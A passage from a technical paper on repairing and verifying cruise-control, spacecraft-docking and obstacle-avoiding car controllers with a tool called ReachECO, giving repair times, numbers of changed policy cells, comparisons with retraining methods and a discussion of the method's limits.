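The experiments used five cruise controllers (ACC), three spacecraft docking controllers (Docking2D) and one car that steers around obstacles (Car2D). The table gives averages for the cruise controllers.

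| Controller | Simulated runs that failed before repair | Time for repair and proof | Policy cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC, losing set known | 12–33% | 2 seconds | 91 |
| ACC, losing set unknown | 12–33% | 19 seconds | 153 |
| Docking2D, first | 0% | 15 minutes | 5 |
| Docking2D, second | 0% | 23 minutes | 0 |
| Docking2D, third | 24% | 65 minutes | 3,309 |
| Car2D | 0% | 42 seconds | 39 |

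ReachECO ended with a proof for every controller in the table, and the cruise-control proofs hold with no time limit. The third docking controller needed the most changes, but it has roughly 690 million policy cells, so the changes affect a tiny part of its behaviour.

The cruise-control experiments also allow a direct comparison with retraining. Kresse and colleagues used the same kind of verifier to find failing states, retrained the controllers on them, and repeated this until a proof succeeded. Retraining took 25 seconds and changed the command in 97% of states, compared with 2 seconds and 8% for ReachECO. Another method, STLGym, retrained ordinary networks using robustness values as rewards, and none of its five controllers avoided collisions in every simulated run.

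Searching for repairs becomes slow when the algorithm has to look many steps ahead. For initial distances up to 30 metres, the cruise-control repairs took 163 seconds on average without a losing set, 29 seconds when ReachECO learned one along the way, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set from the start. Searching 11 possible commands was infeasible for distances up to 100 metres when the losing set was unknown. The 19-second result comes from a search that considered only full braking as an alternative.

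These systems are also fairly easy, with two to four state variables. The cruise-control model allows relative accelerations of 100 m/s², about ten times what an ordinary car can reach by braking. The docking proofs cover a larger initial set than the competition's, but they apply to controllers trained for this study, not to the competition's network.

### Repairing states that were never unsafe

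Counterexample-guided training starts from a failing run, so it works with any controller that a simulator can run and a training method can adjust. The slope-following falsifier also needs a plant and a network with usable derivatives. ReachECO needs a failing enclosure and plant equations that it can bound. It also needs a controller with policy cells, so it does not work with ordinary neural networks.

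A validated failing run shows that at least one state needs a repair, whereas a failing enclosure may contain no real failure. The car in Car2D was safe in all 1,000 simulated runs before the repair, yet its enclosure touched the unsafe set after three steps. Simulated runs almost never visited some of the policy cells that ReachECO changed. The sampling may have missed rare failures there, or the enclosure may have been too loose. The same two explanations are possible for the first docking controller, which had five changed cells and no simulated failure.

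In the braking map, the unknown cell [40, 45] × [17.5, 20] is in fact entirely safe. Raising the braking rate there from 5 to 5.5 m/s² brings the computed gap at the worst corner from −4 metres to zero, which lets the verifier prove the cell safe. The change subjects passengers to harder braking to compensate for a weakness in the verifier. That may be acceptable in exchange for a proof, but a tighter verifier would prove the cell safe without changing the controller.

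Retraining a controller to fix unsafe states can also change how it behaves in states that were never unsafe. The taxiing network's extra training on the runway crossing may have done this.

Starting from an enclosure helps when failures are rare, because counterexample-guided training cannot repair a fault that its search misses, such as the hidden fault in the braking network. If that fault filled one policy cell, ReachECO would read the weak braking command directly, find that the enclosure reaches the wall, and replace the command without simulating a crash.
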